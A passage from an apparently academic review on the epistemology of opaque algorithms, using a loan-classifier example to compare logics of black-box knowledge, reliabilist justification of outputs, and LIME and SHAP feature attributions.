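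The short list could also be wrong. Suppose the lender had refused both the colleague and the neighbour. None of her three candidates would fit, although the stricter rule, s and not d and r, would. A sensible person would conclude that she had left a rule off the list, but Liu and Lorini's logic can't describe her situation. In this logic, the agent may know very little, but she never believes anything false or hears a false report, because the actual classifier is always among the candidates and [φ]ψ counts as true if φ is false of that classifier.

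Learning about a classifier also differs from changing it, and Liu and Lorini's 2021 paper has a separate operator for change. The formula [c := φ]ψ means that ψ holds once every case that satisfies φ has the label c. For instance, if the lender raises its threshold from 2 to 3, the update is refuse := (d ∨ ¬r). The two operators belong to different logics, so neither describes an applicant who wonders whether her colleague was accepted before or after such a change.

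### What the axioms achieve

Unlike the IPO models, Liu and Lorini's black-box logic has its own axiom system, which they prove is sound and complete. Under the axioms, both operators obey the standard modal logic S5, their order makes no difference, every input gets exactly one label, and switching to another candidate classifier doesn't change the input's features. If the number of features is finite, a further axiom requires the same classifier to always give the same input the same label. With infinitely many features, that axiom would be infinitely long, because it mentions every feature of an input, but Liu and Lorini prove that the other axioms are then enough for completeness. They also prove completeness for the versions with updates.

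They also ask how hard it is to check *satisfiability*, that is, whether a formula is true at some pair in some model. For any fixed, finite number of features, the time needed grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. With infinitely many features available, the problem is in NEXPTIME, a class that includes problems whose solution can take exponentially long even for a machine that guesses well. They hoped to improve this second bound in later work. (For the white-box logic of 2021, they prove that the problem is among the hardest in NEXPTIME.)

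The proof of the first result relies on checking the formula in every possible model. Three yes/no features with two labels already allow more than 10⁷⁷ different sets of candidates, which is too many for anyone to check. That number is fixed, so the polynomial bound still holds.

A more serious limitation is logical omniscience, which the IPO models share. A developer with a printout of a network's weights has only one candidate classifier left, so in the logic the network is a white box to her and she knows the sufficient reason for every decision it makes. Of Burrell's causes of opacity, the logic represents secrecy very well but leaves out the difficulty of the mathematics entirely.

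### A known rule and an incomplete form

An agent may also know the classifier's rule but be unsure of the input. Liu and Lorini add this case to their white-box logic by treating the classifier itself as the agent and making only some features visible to it. Kφ, "the agent knows φ", is true if φ holds for every input that has the same visible feature values as the actual one.

In their example, a woman applies online to the lender that rejected Alice. She enters that she is female and owns a flat in the city centre but forgets to say whether she has a job. The system can't determine whether to accept or reject her. It can determine that it should accept her if she has a job, and that her job and her flat would then be the sufficient reason.

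The same definition applies to a human agent, such as a developer who sees part of a file. Suppose she knows the running example's rule, s and (not d or r), and can see that someone has a steady income and no past default. She then knows that the classifier accepts him, even though she can't see how long he has lived at his address. If she can see only a steady income and a past default, she doesn't know the decision. In general, an agent knows the decision exactly when some sufficient reason for it consists entirely of visible features. A sufficient reason therefore shows which questions on a form were enough to settle a case.

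Liu and Lorini prove that satisfiability stays polynomial in this extension if the number of features is fixed and finite. This is unsurprising, because K is then the operator [X], where X is the set of visible features, so it adds nothing new.

The extension still omits two common situations. First, a visible feature always has its true value, so the model cannot represent a credit file that wrongly includes a namesake's default. Second, the agent cannot use the decision to infer the input. Someone who knows the lender's rule and hears that it refused a stranger should consider only the five combinations of values that lead to refusal, but in this logic she still considers all eight because labels are never among the visible features. Modelling someone who is unsure of both the rule and the input would require a combination of Liu and Lorini's two logics, which neither paper provides. Both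 papers model only one agent and leave conversations between several agents to future work.

### Reasons with names

Justification logic records *why* an agent accepts a claim, which none of the models so far does. Its basic formula, t:F, means that t justifies F, and the term t can have parts. Sergei Artemov devised the first such logic, the Logic of Proofs, in which the terms stand for mathematical proofs. Others later gave these logics possible-worlds models, which made it natural to read the terms as the agent's evidence (Luo, Studer and Dastani, 2023, *Providing personalized Explanations*).

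Two rules build complex justifications from simpler ones:

- **Application:** if u:(F → G) and t:F, then (u·t):G.
- **Sum:** if t:F, then (t + u):F and (u + t):F.

Suppose the lender's letter, l, justifies the claim that the lender refuses anyone with a default and a short residence, and the applicant's credit file, c, justifies the claim that she has both. By application, l·c justifies the claim that the lender's rule refuses her. The term l·c shows that this conclusion depends on both the letter and the file, so if the default turns out to belong to someone else with the same name, anyone can see that the justification needs rechecking. An operator such as B, for belief, would represent only that the agent believed the conclusion.

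Sum combines evidence but adds no new conclusions. If the applicant puts the letter and the file into one folder, written l + c, the folder justifies whatever either document justified alone.

These rules handle one case that the formal IPO model got wrong. Under its operator □, the auditor had no evidence for her conclusion about which version of the classifier had made a decision, because she had to combine two clues, the date and the layout of the letter. In justification logic, if t is the date, u the layout, and e her justification for the step from both clues to the conclusion, then (e·t)·u justifies the conclusion and records how she combined the clues.

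Contradictory evidence is harder to handle. If t justified p and u justified ¬p, the combined evidence t + u would justify both, and the agent could use application to construct a justification for a contradiction. Artemov's logic avoids this by assuming that whatever has a justification is true, which is reasonable for mathematical proofs but not for credit files.

### Explanation as a conversation

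The application rule makes agents ideal reasoners, since an agent with justifications for F → G and for F automatically has one for G. Luo and colleagues therefore drop the rule. In their model, an agent may have good grounds for two claims without combining them, "which becomes the reason why agents need explanations".

In this model, an explanation is a tree with the hypotheses at the top and the claim to be explained at the bottom. Each step derives a claim from those above it. The listener tries to build a justification with the same structure. If she lacks a justification for a hypothesis, she uses a *variable* in place of the missing justification to mark an open assumption. If she can't justify a step, she uses a variable in place of the whole justification for the claim that the step derives. She understands the explanation if her finished justification for the conclusion contains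 no variables.

Suppose a loan officer tells an applicant that she has a default and a short residence, that the lender refuses anyone who has both, and that this is why it refused her. She has her own records, m, for the first hypothesis and can follow the reasoning, e, but she has only the officer's word for the rule. Her justification for the conclusion is (e·m)·x, where x is a variable for the missing grounds. To help her, the officer should explain the rule rather than her default. If he shows her the lender's written policy, she can replace x with it. An applicant who already knew the policy but needed help with the reasoning would need a different reply.

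Luo and colleagues prove that such a conversation will end with the listener having a justification for the original claim, as long as the explainer is aware of an explanation that the listener understands. This result is useful for a short rule, but it assumes that such an explanation exists, which is the main question for a large network.

Luo and colleagues' model represents the developer with the printout better than Liu and Lorini's does, because she may have justifications for all the weights but lack them for some of the steps from the weights to a label. Still, what Luo and colleagues call understanding is closer to what Durán and Formanek mean by surveying an argument. Beisbart's super-scientist, Susan, would count as understanding a huge computation because she has checked every step, even though she doesn't grasp why it gives its result. An applicant who follows the officer's explanation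 perfectly but doubts one of his hypotheses would not count as understanding it. The model also keeps the assumption that a justification without variables is never wrong, so it can't describe an officer who convinces the applicant with a false explanation.

### Trusting a program under one name

An agent may have excellent grounds for relying on a program but fail to recognise the same program elsewhere. *A Logic of Knowledge and Justifications, with an Application to Computational Trust* (Genco, 2024) gives the example of someone who trusts software from an official website but not a pirated copy with exactly the same code. Similarly, if a supplier sold one classifier to two lenders under different names, a loan officer who had read a good test report on the first product might distrust the second.

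Most logics of knowledge with an identity sign can't describe this officer, because they let us replace one name with another name for the same thing even inside a statement about what someone knows. Genco's logic forbids this replacement inside both of its main operators. KₐA means that agent a believes A and that A is true, whether or not a has any reason for the belief, and j:A means that j is evidence for A. To make the restriction work, Genco lets two names refer to the same thing at one state of a model and to different things at another. The officer can then know that the first product is accurate without knowing that the second is, even when the two products are the same at the actual state.

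Genco defines trust by combining the operators. An agent trusts a program with a task if she is aware that some justification supports the claim that the program performs the task. A justification she has never heard of isn't enough, which seems right for the officer who hasn't seen a report under the second name.

Genco proves the logic sound and complete, and sketches how to apply it to programs whose workings the agent can't see. The agent may know, for instance, that a program gives one output with probability 1/3 and another with probability 2/3, without knowing how it produces them. Genco leaves a full theory of trust in such programs for later work.

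In this logic, evidence depends on presentation even more than knowledge does. Genco gives a model in which j justifies "P and Q" but nothing justifies "Q and P", although the two are logically equivalent. This is possible because the logic omits the usual rule that every provable statement has a justification. Genco argues that a proof nobody has found or understood may have no effect on anyone's trust. That is a good reason to omit the rule, but someone who has evidence of a steady income and a short residence surely has evidence of a short residence and a steady income. The logic needs some way to ignore differences that don't matter to the agent.

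A larger problem with the definition of trust is that an agent can trust a program with a task only if the program really performs it. Genco compares justifications to the evidence in a court case, which need not be conclusive, but one of the rules derives A from j:A, so a justified claim is always true. The definition therefore can't describe an officer who trusts a bad classifier because of a misleading report. A lender has more reason to fear that mistake than failing to trust a good classifier because of its name, which the definition does allow.

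### A classifier that can answer "I don't know"

In all these models except Liu and Lorini's treatment of incomplete forms, the ignorant agent is a person. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, first circulated in 2019, made an early attempt to apply a justification condition to the machine itself. They treat a neural network's prediction as its belief and look for support among the training examples most similar to the new case, both in the original data and in the network's hidden layers. If all the similar examples have the predicted label, their *epistemic classifier* adds "I know" to its prediction. If only some do, it adds "I may know". If none do, or if some layer contains no similar examples, it adds "I don't know".

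Virani and colleagues do this because a classifier's average accuracy doesn't show when a particular case is unlike anything in the training data. "I don't know" is a sensible answer for such a case. The other two answers work less well for loans. Some past borrowers with the refused applicant's values repaid and others didn't, so the similar examples have both labels and the answer is "I may know". Virani and colleagues take that answer to mean that more information is needed, but more records of the same three features would show the same mixture. And because the answer depends only on which labels appear, not on how often, one unusual borrower among thousands has the same effect as an even split, much as one careless audit could block a belief in the IPO model.

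### The models compared

The loan officer's manual and email disagree about the lender's rule, so he needs a model in which an agent can have evidence on both sides and can trace each conclusion to its source. The IPO models allow evidence on both sides, and justification logic allows conclusions to be traced, but no model in the table allows both.

| Model | What is unknown | Are reasons explicit? | Is conflicting evidence allowed? | What has been proved? |
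|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO models | Input, procedure or output | No | Yes | No axiom system of their own, though the 2022 version can use that of the older evidence logic |
| Liu and Lorini, black box | Which classifier is the real one | No | No | Soundness and completeness; satisfiability is polynomial for a fixed, finite number of features and in NEXPTIME for infinitely many |
| Liu and Lorini, incomplete input | Some features of the case | No | No | Satisfiability is polynomial for a fixed, finite number of features |
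| Luo and colleagues | Grounds for the hypotheses or steps of an explanation | Yes | No | The conversation succeeds if a suitable explanation exists |
| Genco | Whether two names refer to the same program | Yes | No | Soundness and completeness |
| Virani and colleagues | The right label for a new case | Partly, as similar training examples | Yes, and it leads to "I may know" | How the shares of the three answers change as more distant examples count as similar |

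## Can a good track record justify an output that nobody can check?

A loan officer can't check how a classifier arrived at the output "refuse". But he may know that the classifier has usually been right, and people rely on many things for that reason alone. Drivers, for example, rely on fuel gauges, though few could explain how they work.

Whether a good track record is enough depends on an older dispute about what justifies any belief. *Internalists* hold that the justification must be something the believer can become aware of, such as evidence. *Externalists* hold that it can also depend on facts the believer is unaware of. *Reliabilism*, the best-known externalist view, holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can inspect that process.

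### Two definitions

Durán brings this dispute to algorithms in *Beyond Transparency*. On the internalist view, as he defines it, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if she meets two conditions:

- She has seen, directly or indirectly, how the output depends on the algorithm's workings.
- She has reasons to believe that it really does depend on them in that way.

He calls his own view *computational reliabilism*. On this view, she is justified in believing the output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A system is reliable if most of its outputs are true, and to achieve this, people must have designed, coded and maintained it in accordance with a range of *reliability indicators*. (Durán uses "true" loosely, so that it includes outputs that are accurate enough for their purpose. The "system" includes the people and practices around the program.)

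Suppose the lender's developer has the applicant's file and works through the calculation that leads to the refusal. She meets both internalist conditions for the output "refuse", while the officer, who sees only the label, meets neither. On Durán's view, each of them is justified in believing the output if and only if the lender's system is reliable.

If the lender refused everyone whose surname began with M, the developer could see exactly how each refusal depended on the rule but would have no reason to think any refusal was correct. The internalist definition therefore needs a third condition, that she has reason to believe the rule leads to correct labels. In a footnote, Durán mentions a stronger internalism that also draws on knowledge of the patterns in the world that the algorithm tracks. An internalist of this kind could even accept a track record as a reason, as long as the person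 knows about it.

Computational reliabilism doesn't require the applicant to know that the lender's system is reliable. Suppose she receives identical refusal letters from two lenders, only one of which has a reliable system, and she believes that both refusals are correct. By Durán's definition, one of these beliefs is justified and the other isn't, although nothing she knows distinguishes them. Reliabilists accept this because they think the same is true of perception, where people are justified in believing what they see without knowing whether, or why, their eyes are reliable.

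### Why not insist on seeing the workings?

The main argument for reliabilism is that nobody can meet the alternative standard, transparency. Humphreys observed that a person could in principle follow any computation if the machine ran slowly enough, but that science needs the machine's speed. Durán (2025) recounts in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that Humphreys concluded that computational science must stop requiring transparency.

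Durán and Formanek reply to the sceptic that if believing a result required surveying every step of the computation, scientists would not be justified in believing the results of most simulations. But they are justified in believing many of them, so surveying every step can't be necessary. Similarly, mathematicians can't check one by one that every composite number is a product of primes, because there are infinitely many, so they rely on general methods of proof.

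A determined sceptic will deny that scientists are justified. Even if they are, the argument shows only that surveying isn't necessary for justification, not that reliability is enough when the believer has no evidence of it. Scientists who believe a simulation usually have such evidence, because they have compared it with measurements. The argument also doesn't excuse the lender's secrecy in the running example, since anyone can survey its three-feature rule in a minute.

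### Reliability and its indicators

A track record is evidence of reliability, but it isn't the same thing. Durán takes reliability to be a propensity to produce true outputs across an appropriate range of cases. A bad classifier can label its first 20 cases correctly by luck, so Durán looks for three kinds of signs that the success will continue.

| Kind of indicator | What it includes | What it could be for a lender |
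|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Careful data collection, tests against known cases, treatment of errors, methods with a history of success | Tests on past borrowers whose records the developers kept out of the training |
| Computer-based scientific practice | Expert knowledge, and a connection to established concepts and theories | Specialists' knowledge of why people fail to repay |
| Social construction of reliability | Debate, replication, and acceptance or rejection by the relevant communities | Outside researchers and borrowers' groups who can examine and dispute the results |

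Durán uses a notorious face classifier to show why good test results aren't enough. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people. It scored 0.954 on a common measure, the area under the ROC curve. Durán reads this as about 95% correct classifications, though strictly it is the probability that the network rates a random criminal as more likely to be a criminal than a random non-criminal. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had not simply memorised the photographs.

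Durán still denies that the network's outputs are justified. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to any theory or evidence about criminality. He adds that developers can manufacture high accuracy by choosing the data and adjusting the settings until the figures look good.

His conclusion is right, but it doesn't follow easily from his definition. If 95% of the network's outputs were true in every suitable population, it would produce true outputs most of the time, however little criminology its developers knew. A better objection is that a score on one collection of photographs is weak evidence about other faces. The network may have learned a difference that exists only in that collection, and the lack of any good theory connecting faces with crime makes this more likely. The indicators are therefore evidence of reliability, as a test score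 is, rather than a further requirement.

The social indicators make up for some of what testing misses. After the drug-discovery system BenevolentAI identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19, other researchers warned that the drug might expose patients with weak immune systems to other viruses. The system's developers accepted this limit on where its results applied. But Durán doesn't say how to weigh the indicators when they conflict, and he admits that the question is open. His account therefore doesn't settle whether a lender's algorithm is justified if it has excellent test results but draws strong criticism.

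### Who checks the indicators?

A test result is reliable only if the test is reliable. Durán and Formanek discuss a simulation of segregation that starts from random distributions. If the program that generates the random numbers is faulty, nobody should trust the simulation's result. Similarly, a lender's accuracy figures depend on its repayment records, and those records depend on accounting software that somebody else has tested.

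Traditional reliabilists hold that if a process is in fact reliable, its results are justified, even if nobody has shown that it is reliable. Durán and Formanek find this unsatisfactory because it can't explain why scientists put so much effort into testing. They propose that a person can have a justified belief by relying on a reliable computation, but that she must give reasons if she claims that a particular test is reliable. They concede that they can't say where the resulting chain of reasons ends.

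Internalists have the same difficulty. A developer who reads a network's weights from a printout relies on the printer and the software behind it. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, use a version of this point against programs that explain other programs. The explaining program may itself be opaque, so the belief that it describes the other program correctly also needs justification. But if an unfinished chain of reasons defeats transparency, it also defeats computational reliabilism. It is more sensible to accept that every chain stops somewhere and to ask whether anybody has good reason to doubt the point where it stops.

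Durán and Formanek's compromise also separates having justification from being able to show it. An officer may only need to have justification to form a reasonable belief. A lender that has to defend a refusal to someone else must be able to show its justification, so the test reports must exist and someone must have read them.

### A rare but terrible mistake

Humphreys objected that the share of correct outputs can't be all that matters. Durán illustrates the objection with a program that identifies suspects from pictures of their faces and has an excellent record until it identifies an innocent person. One mistake hardly changes the percentage, but Humphreys held that a mistake this serious is enough reason to stop calling the program reliable. Durán also mentions the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its engineers had reused navigation software that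 worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's horizontal velocity was too large for the 16-bit number the software tried to store it in.

Durán's reply depends on the cause of the mistake. It may have been bad luck, such as a random hardware fault. To find out, one should run the program again under similar conditions, and if the same serious mistake recurs, it is almost certainly systematic. This test would detect a flipped bit, but it does little else for a classifier like the lender's, which always gives the same label for the same values. (Nor can one rerun a rocket launch, as a reviewer pointed out to Durán.)

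If the mistake is systematic, he offers three other conditions. When circumstances have changed, as they did for face recognition when people began to wear masks, users should suspend their belief in the program's reliability until the old circumstances return or developers adapt the program. When users have relied on a bad indicator, they must give it up as soon as a better one is available that would undermine their belief in the output. When an indicator is missing, the community of experts may overrule the others. His example is NarxCare, a program that flagged a patient for suspected drug misuse because prescriptions for her pets were under her name. Doctors could have discovered this by checking her medical history.

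All these conditions describe what to do after somebody has noticed a mistake. In lending, wrongful refusals usually stay hidden, because someone who gets no loan can't show that she would have repaid it. Durán recommends extra checks only in critical cases, since checking every output would defeat the purpose of the program, but every refusal may be critical to the applicant.

It is also unclear why the seriousness of a mistake should affect belief. If a program is wrong once in 10,000 cases, its next output is very probably right, however terrible the one mistake was. A terrible mistake is a reason not to act on the output alone, but it gives us reason to doubt the output only if it suggests that more mistakes will follow, as when a doctor mistakes a hand for a foot.

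*Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, by Sullivan, connects belief and seriousness more convincingly, by making the amount of evidence needed depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Sullivan compares two networks built by roughly the same method, one that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and one that guesses people's sexual orientation from their faces. The second network needs much more outside support, partly because people have used earlier theories about faces to justify racism and eugenics. On this view, the same high accuracy rate can be enough for one program but not for another.

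### When the record no longer applies

A process that is normally reliable can mislead in an unusual environment. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with dragonflies, which find water by the polarised light it reflects. Oil polarises light even more strongly, so dragonflies sometimes land in a pool of it and get stuck. Smart and colleagues warn that machine learning models, too, can fail on data unlike their training data.

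Durán reports that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but that only a fraction of its outputs in South Korea and Denmark matched the local doctors' best judgement. He concludes that a system may be reliable only locally.

The same problem can arise within one country when the economy changes. If a lender collected its records while jobs were plentiful, a steady income may have been a very good sign of repayment. In a recession, a borrower may lose that income a month after taking the loan. The classifier will still produce the same labels, so the loan officer can't tell from them that its track record no longer applies. Smart and colleagues therefore recommend regular checks of how well a model still fits the people it serves. With five-year loans, however, even a prompt check may come too late, because the lender will have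 lent to many more people before it learns whether the earlier borrowers repaid.

### Ninety-five per cent of whom?

Suppose the lender tests its classifier on 10,000 past borrowers whose records the developers didn't use in training. A label is correct if it is "accept" for someone who repaid or "refuse" for someone who didn't. The classifier labels 9,500 of the 10,000 correctly, but only 350 of the 500 who were under 25, as the applicant is.

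The table adds two narrower groups to which the applicant also belongs.

| Past borrowers | Number | Correct labels | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |
| Under 25 | 500 | 350 | 70% |
| Under 25 and labelled "refuse" | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Under 25, labelled "refuse", with her three feature values | 8 | 5 | 62.5% |

She belongs to all four groups, and the problem of deciding which rate justifies a belief about her is called the *reference-class problem*. It is closely related to the generality problem for reliabilism in epistemology.

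The 95% rate is a poor guide for anyone who knows that the borrower is under 25. Borrowers under 25 make up 5% of the test but account for 30% of the mistakes (150 of 500). The 70% rate for this group is better, but it still combines acceptances and refusals. The classifier labelled 300 of these borrowers "accept" and was right about 270 (90%). It labelled the other 200 "refuse" and was right about only 80 (40%). The officer wants to know whether *this refusal* is correct, so the successful acceptances are irrelevant.

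The narrowest group matches her best, but it contains only eight people. If one of them had acted differently, the rate would have changed by 12.5 percentage points, and by the usual statistical standard the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. If we kept adding her characteristics, we would eventually reach a group that contained only her and provided no evidence. A reasonable policy is to use the narrowest group that has enough cases, unless the officer knows something else that makes her unusual. Here, that is the group with 200 people.

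The record therefore doesn't justify the belief that the applicant would fail to repay, since 60% of the applicants refused in such cases would have repaid. It may justify the belief that she is too risky *for this lender*. If an unpaid loan costs the lender nine times what a repaid one earns, the lender loses money on average from borrowers whose risk of default is above 10%, and hers is 40%. The officer can't use a claim of "95% accuracy" until he knows which of these beliefs it is meant to support.

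Internalists can accept that an officer who knows only the 95% figure has some justification for the output and loses it when he sees the breakdown. For a reliabilist, seeing the breakdown doesn't settle whether he is justified, because that depends on which range of cases determines the system's reliability. Durán's phrase "an appropriate range of cases" doesn't specify the range. Durán quotes the philosopher Buijsman's argument that reliabilists need a method for determining it, but Durán doesn't provide one.

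Without such a method, a system is too easy to defend. Durán describes NarxCare as reliable for everyone except the patient with the pets, and BenevolentAI as reliable for everyone except people with immune deficiencies. If we could exclude a system's failures after seeing them, any system would count as reliable. Developers should have to choose the groups before they know the results, and include groups they have reason to expect are different.

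The melanoma network shows that this problem also arises in practice. It outperformed dermatologists on new images, but Sullivan notes that it is accurate only on white skin because its training data were biased. Its overall score therefore gives a dark-skinned patient no reason to believe its diagnosis of her mole.

### A justified diagnosis and a justified treatment

Durán and Jongsma apply computational reliabilism to medicine. Their imaginary program, dose-AI, calculates doses of chemotherapy. They argue that if it is reliable, medical staff are justified in trusting that a dose is right, even if no human can follow the calculation. But they say that being justified in trusting the result is "necessary but not sufficient" for being justified in *acting* on it.

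Durán and Jongsma give the example of a program that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a dangerous infection. When it reports an increased risk, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups believe the prediction and want to put safety first. Making the program more accurate or more transparent wouldn't settle their disagreement. Durán and Jongsma conclude that doctors must still deliberate, with patients where possible, about what to do.

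Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) accept this gap in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, a reply published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. They say a doctor might be justified in believing a black box's diagnosis of cancer without being justified in giving chemotherapy. However, they add that reasons for belief and reasons for action aren't always easy to separate, especially in medicine.

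Somebody had to decide how high a baby's risk must be before the sepsis program reports it. A threshold of 5% will raise many false alarms, while a threshold of 40% will miss many infections. The choice depends on how bad each mistake is, which is a moral question, so the output the doctors receive already depends on somebody's answer to it. The same is true of the lender's threshold of 2. Justified belief is still distinct from justified action, but we can't assume that all the moral decisions come after the output.

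Durán and Jongsma's view of transparency is also less settled than their title suggests. They say that computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency, but later suggest adding it to the list of indicators and call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing an algorithm's reliability. If it were necessary, no black box could be shown to be reliable. They probably mean that some insight into how a system works can strengthen the case for relying on it, which is true. With the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk, the readable rule revealed a danger that didn't show in the accuracy figures.

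### Where reliability isn't enough

Smart and colleagues accept reliabilism about epistemic justification. They think anyone who uses a black box's output in an important decision is a reliabilist in practice, since no other kind of justification is available. Calls for explanations are therefore probably misplaced if their purpose is to show that the output is true.

Smart and colleagues deny that reliability can provide moral justification. When a court, hospital or bank makes a decision that matters greatly to someone, that person must be able to contest it, new facts must be able to overturn it, and someone must answer for it. A prisoner can't tell a risk-scoring program about extenuating circumstances. The program's prediction of how many in a group of 10,000 prisoners the police will arrest again may be well supported, but it doesn't explain why he is likely to be among them. Smart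 and colleagues also mention lending, because a refused loan can change a person's life. Their remedy is a "wrapper" of human processes around the model, designed and tested to meet these requirements.

An applicant's ability to contest a decision depends more on the lender's appeals process than on whether the model is opaque. A lender could print its one-line rule on every letter and still refuse to hear appeals. Another could use a network that nobody understands but have a person with real authority review each disputed case. In that review, the applicant could show that the default belonged to someone else, or that she missed her payments because her employer went bankrupt. Smart and colleagues rely on this in their own remedy, which changes the institution and leaves the model as it is.

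Still, opacity makes an appeal harder. If the applicant doesn't know that the length of her residence counted against her, she won't think to mention that she moved to look after her mother. And if the reviewer doesn't know why the classifier refused her, he can't tell whether it has already taken her new information into account. He may give the information too much weight, or defer to the classifier because it is 95% accurate.

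### Experts are black boxes too

In an example that Smart and colleagues take from the philosopher Richard Feldman, an expert bird-watcher and a novice both correctly identify a bird. The novice is guessing, so only the expert is justified. But the expert can't describe how she identified the bird. If we still accept her identification, it seems unfair to reject a bird classifier with an equally good record because it gives no explanation.

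Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, suggest that this double standard is common. Human decision-makers are often as inscrutable as algorithms, but people worry less about them, partly because they mistakenly think they understand human decisions better. Durán and Jongsma also point out that doctors use MRI scanners without fully understanding them, and that we still hold doctors responsible for how they use the scanners.

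The scanner is a weaker comparison than the bird-watcher. A doctor who doesn't understand the scanner can rely on physicists and engineers who do, but there may be nobody who understands why a large network gives a particular output. Nobody understands the bird-watcher's process either, so the question is whether relying on her differs from relying on the network in some other way.

A classifier is easier to test than a loan officer. A lender can run it on 10,000 old cases overnight, while an officer may need years to decide that many and will get tired. On a reliabilist view, this is an advantage for the classifier. But an officer can respond to something that isn't on the form, such as a fact about the applicant's mother, which the classifier in the running example can't consider because none of its three features records it.

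A shared classifier also repeats its mistakes across lenders. Suppose five lenders each employ an officer who would wrongly refuse 30% of people like the applicant, and the officers make their mistakes independently. The chance that all five wrongly refuse her is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If the lenders instead buy the same classifier, with the same 30% error rate, and enter the same information, the chance is 30%. Real officers share prejudices, so the true difference is smaller. But a borrower wrongly refused by one officer can usually hope that another will decide differently, and a shared classifier removes that chance even if it is as accurate as the officers it replaced.

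### Does a track record make an algorithm transparent?

The informal IPO model doesn't specify what kind of epistemic justification a person needs for each component. If reliabilism is correct, the loan officer can have justification for the output without having it for the procedure. The classifier is then still opaque to him, because he lacks justification for one of its components.

A good track record may justify *using* a procedure without giving grounds for a belief about what the procedure is. Suppose two rules differ only in how they treat one kind of applicant, and nobody of that kind was in the test. The rules then have identical records, so the officer can't tell from the record which one the lender uses.

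Durán instead suggests that opacity, whether it comes from the complexity of algorithms or the limits of human minds, is a lack of justification for the output. On that description, a reliable network wouldn't be opaque. Yet he and Jongsma also say that computational reliabilism doesn't try to solve opacity and only bypasses it. The IPO model more clearly describes the officer as someone who has good grounds for the output but doesn't know how the classifier produced it.

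The formal versions of the model leave less room for a track record to justify an output. The 2022 version requires the officer to believe the output, and its logic has no probabilities. If a 95% record leaves open a possible world where the label is wrong, as it surely should, he doesn't believe the output and has no justification for it. If we ignore that world, he believes the label is correct and, by the same reasoning, so is each of the next 10,000. In the evidence logic behind the model, anyone who believes each of several claims also believes them all together. He would therefore believe that the classifier will make no mistakes in 10,000 cases, although we would expect about 500 from its record.

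The 2023 version has the opposite fault, because he can meet its output condition without any record. Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero's later notion of trust is based on observed frequencies, which is much closer to what a track record provides.

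## Do explanations supply the missing justification and make trust better founded?

A loan officer who knows that a classifier is usually right still can't tell an applicant why it refused her. Lenders often try to supply a reason with a *post hoc explanation*, an account of the decision that a separate program produces afterwards. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, describe this practice as nearly standard in credit risk management.

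Two of the best-known methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Both give each feature of a case a number, called a *feature attribution*, for how much it contributed to the result. The lender's three-feature rule is a good test for them because anyone can see what the rule does and compare it with the attributions.

### LIME: a simple model of similar cases

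LIME creates altered copies of the applicant's file, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a simple model to the answers. The simple model is usually a weighted sum of a few features, and its weights are the explanation. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) gives the formula as

ξ(x) = arg min L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

Here f is the classifier, x is the case to explain and g is a candidate for the simple model. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and πₓ weights each altered copy by its similarity to x. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. LIME chooses the g with the lowest total of L and Ω(g). In an example Durán uses, a program predicts that a patient has the flu. LIME lists sneezing and a headache as evidence for the prediction and the lack of fatigue as evidence against it.

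The lender's rule has only eight possible cases, so we can use all of them instead of a random sample. Let 1 mean "accept" and 0 mean "refuse". If all eight cases count equally, the best-fitting weighted sum has coefficients of +0.75 for the applicant's steady income, −0.25 for her past default and −0.25 for her short residence. If each further difference from the applicant divides a case's weight by four, the coefficients become +0.36, −0.64 and −0.64.

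Income is therefore the most important feature under the first setting and the least important under the second. Neither result is mistaken, because the lack of a steady income leads to most of the refusals across all eight cases, while the default and the residence matter more among people very similar to the applicant. But the first model is a poor guide to her own case, since it predicts 0.5 for her, halfway between "accept" and "refuse", while the second predicts about 0.1.

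### SHAP: shares of a prediction

SHAP uses the *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. To apply it to the applicant, suppose that each feature is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the others. Before we know anything about a person, the chance that the rule accepts them is 3/8. We then reveal the applicant's features one at a time and record how much each one changes that chance.

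If we reveal her steady income first, the chance rises from 3/8 to 3/4. Revealing her default then reduces it to 1/2, since she now needs a long residence to be approved, and revealing her short residence reduces it to 0. These changes depend on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is its average change over all six orders.

| Order | Steady income | Past default | Short residence |
|---|---|---|---|
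| income, default, residence | +3/8 | −2/8 | −4/8 |
| income, residence, default | +3/8 | −4/8 | −2/8 |
| default, income, residence | +2/8 | −1/8 | −4/8 |
| default, residence, income | 0 | −1/8 | −2/8 |
| residence, income, default | +2/8 | −4/8 | −1/8 |
| residence, default, income | 0 | −2/8 | −1/8 |
| **Average** | **+5/24** | **−7/24** | **−7/24** |

The three averages add up to −3/8, which is the applicant's result of 0 minus the average chance of 3/8. This makes SHAP attractive, since it leaves no part of the result unexplained. With thirty features, there are more than a billion combinations to average over, so in practice programs estimate the values from a sample of them.

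### What the shares leave open

The numbers show that the applicant's default and short residence contributed equally to the gap between her result and the average, and that her income reduced the gap. Readers can easily infer more than the numbers support.

She can't learn from the shares what would have happened if something had been different. Without the default, her result would have risen from 0 to 1, not by 7/24. Her income has a positive share but made no difference, because the rule refuses anyone with a default and a short residence. A sufficient reason for the refusal would therefore leave her income out.

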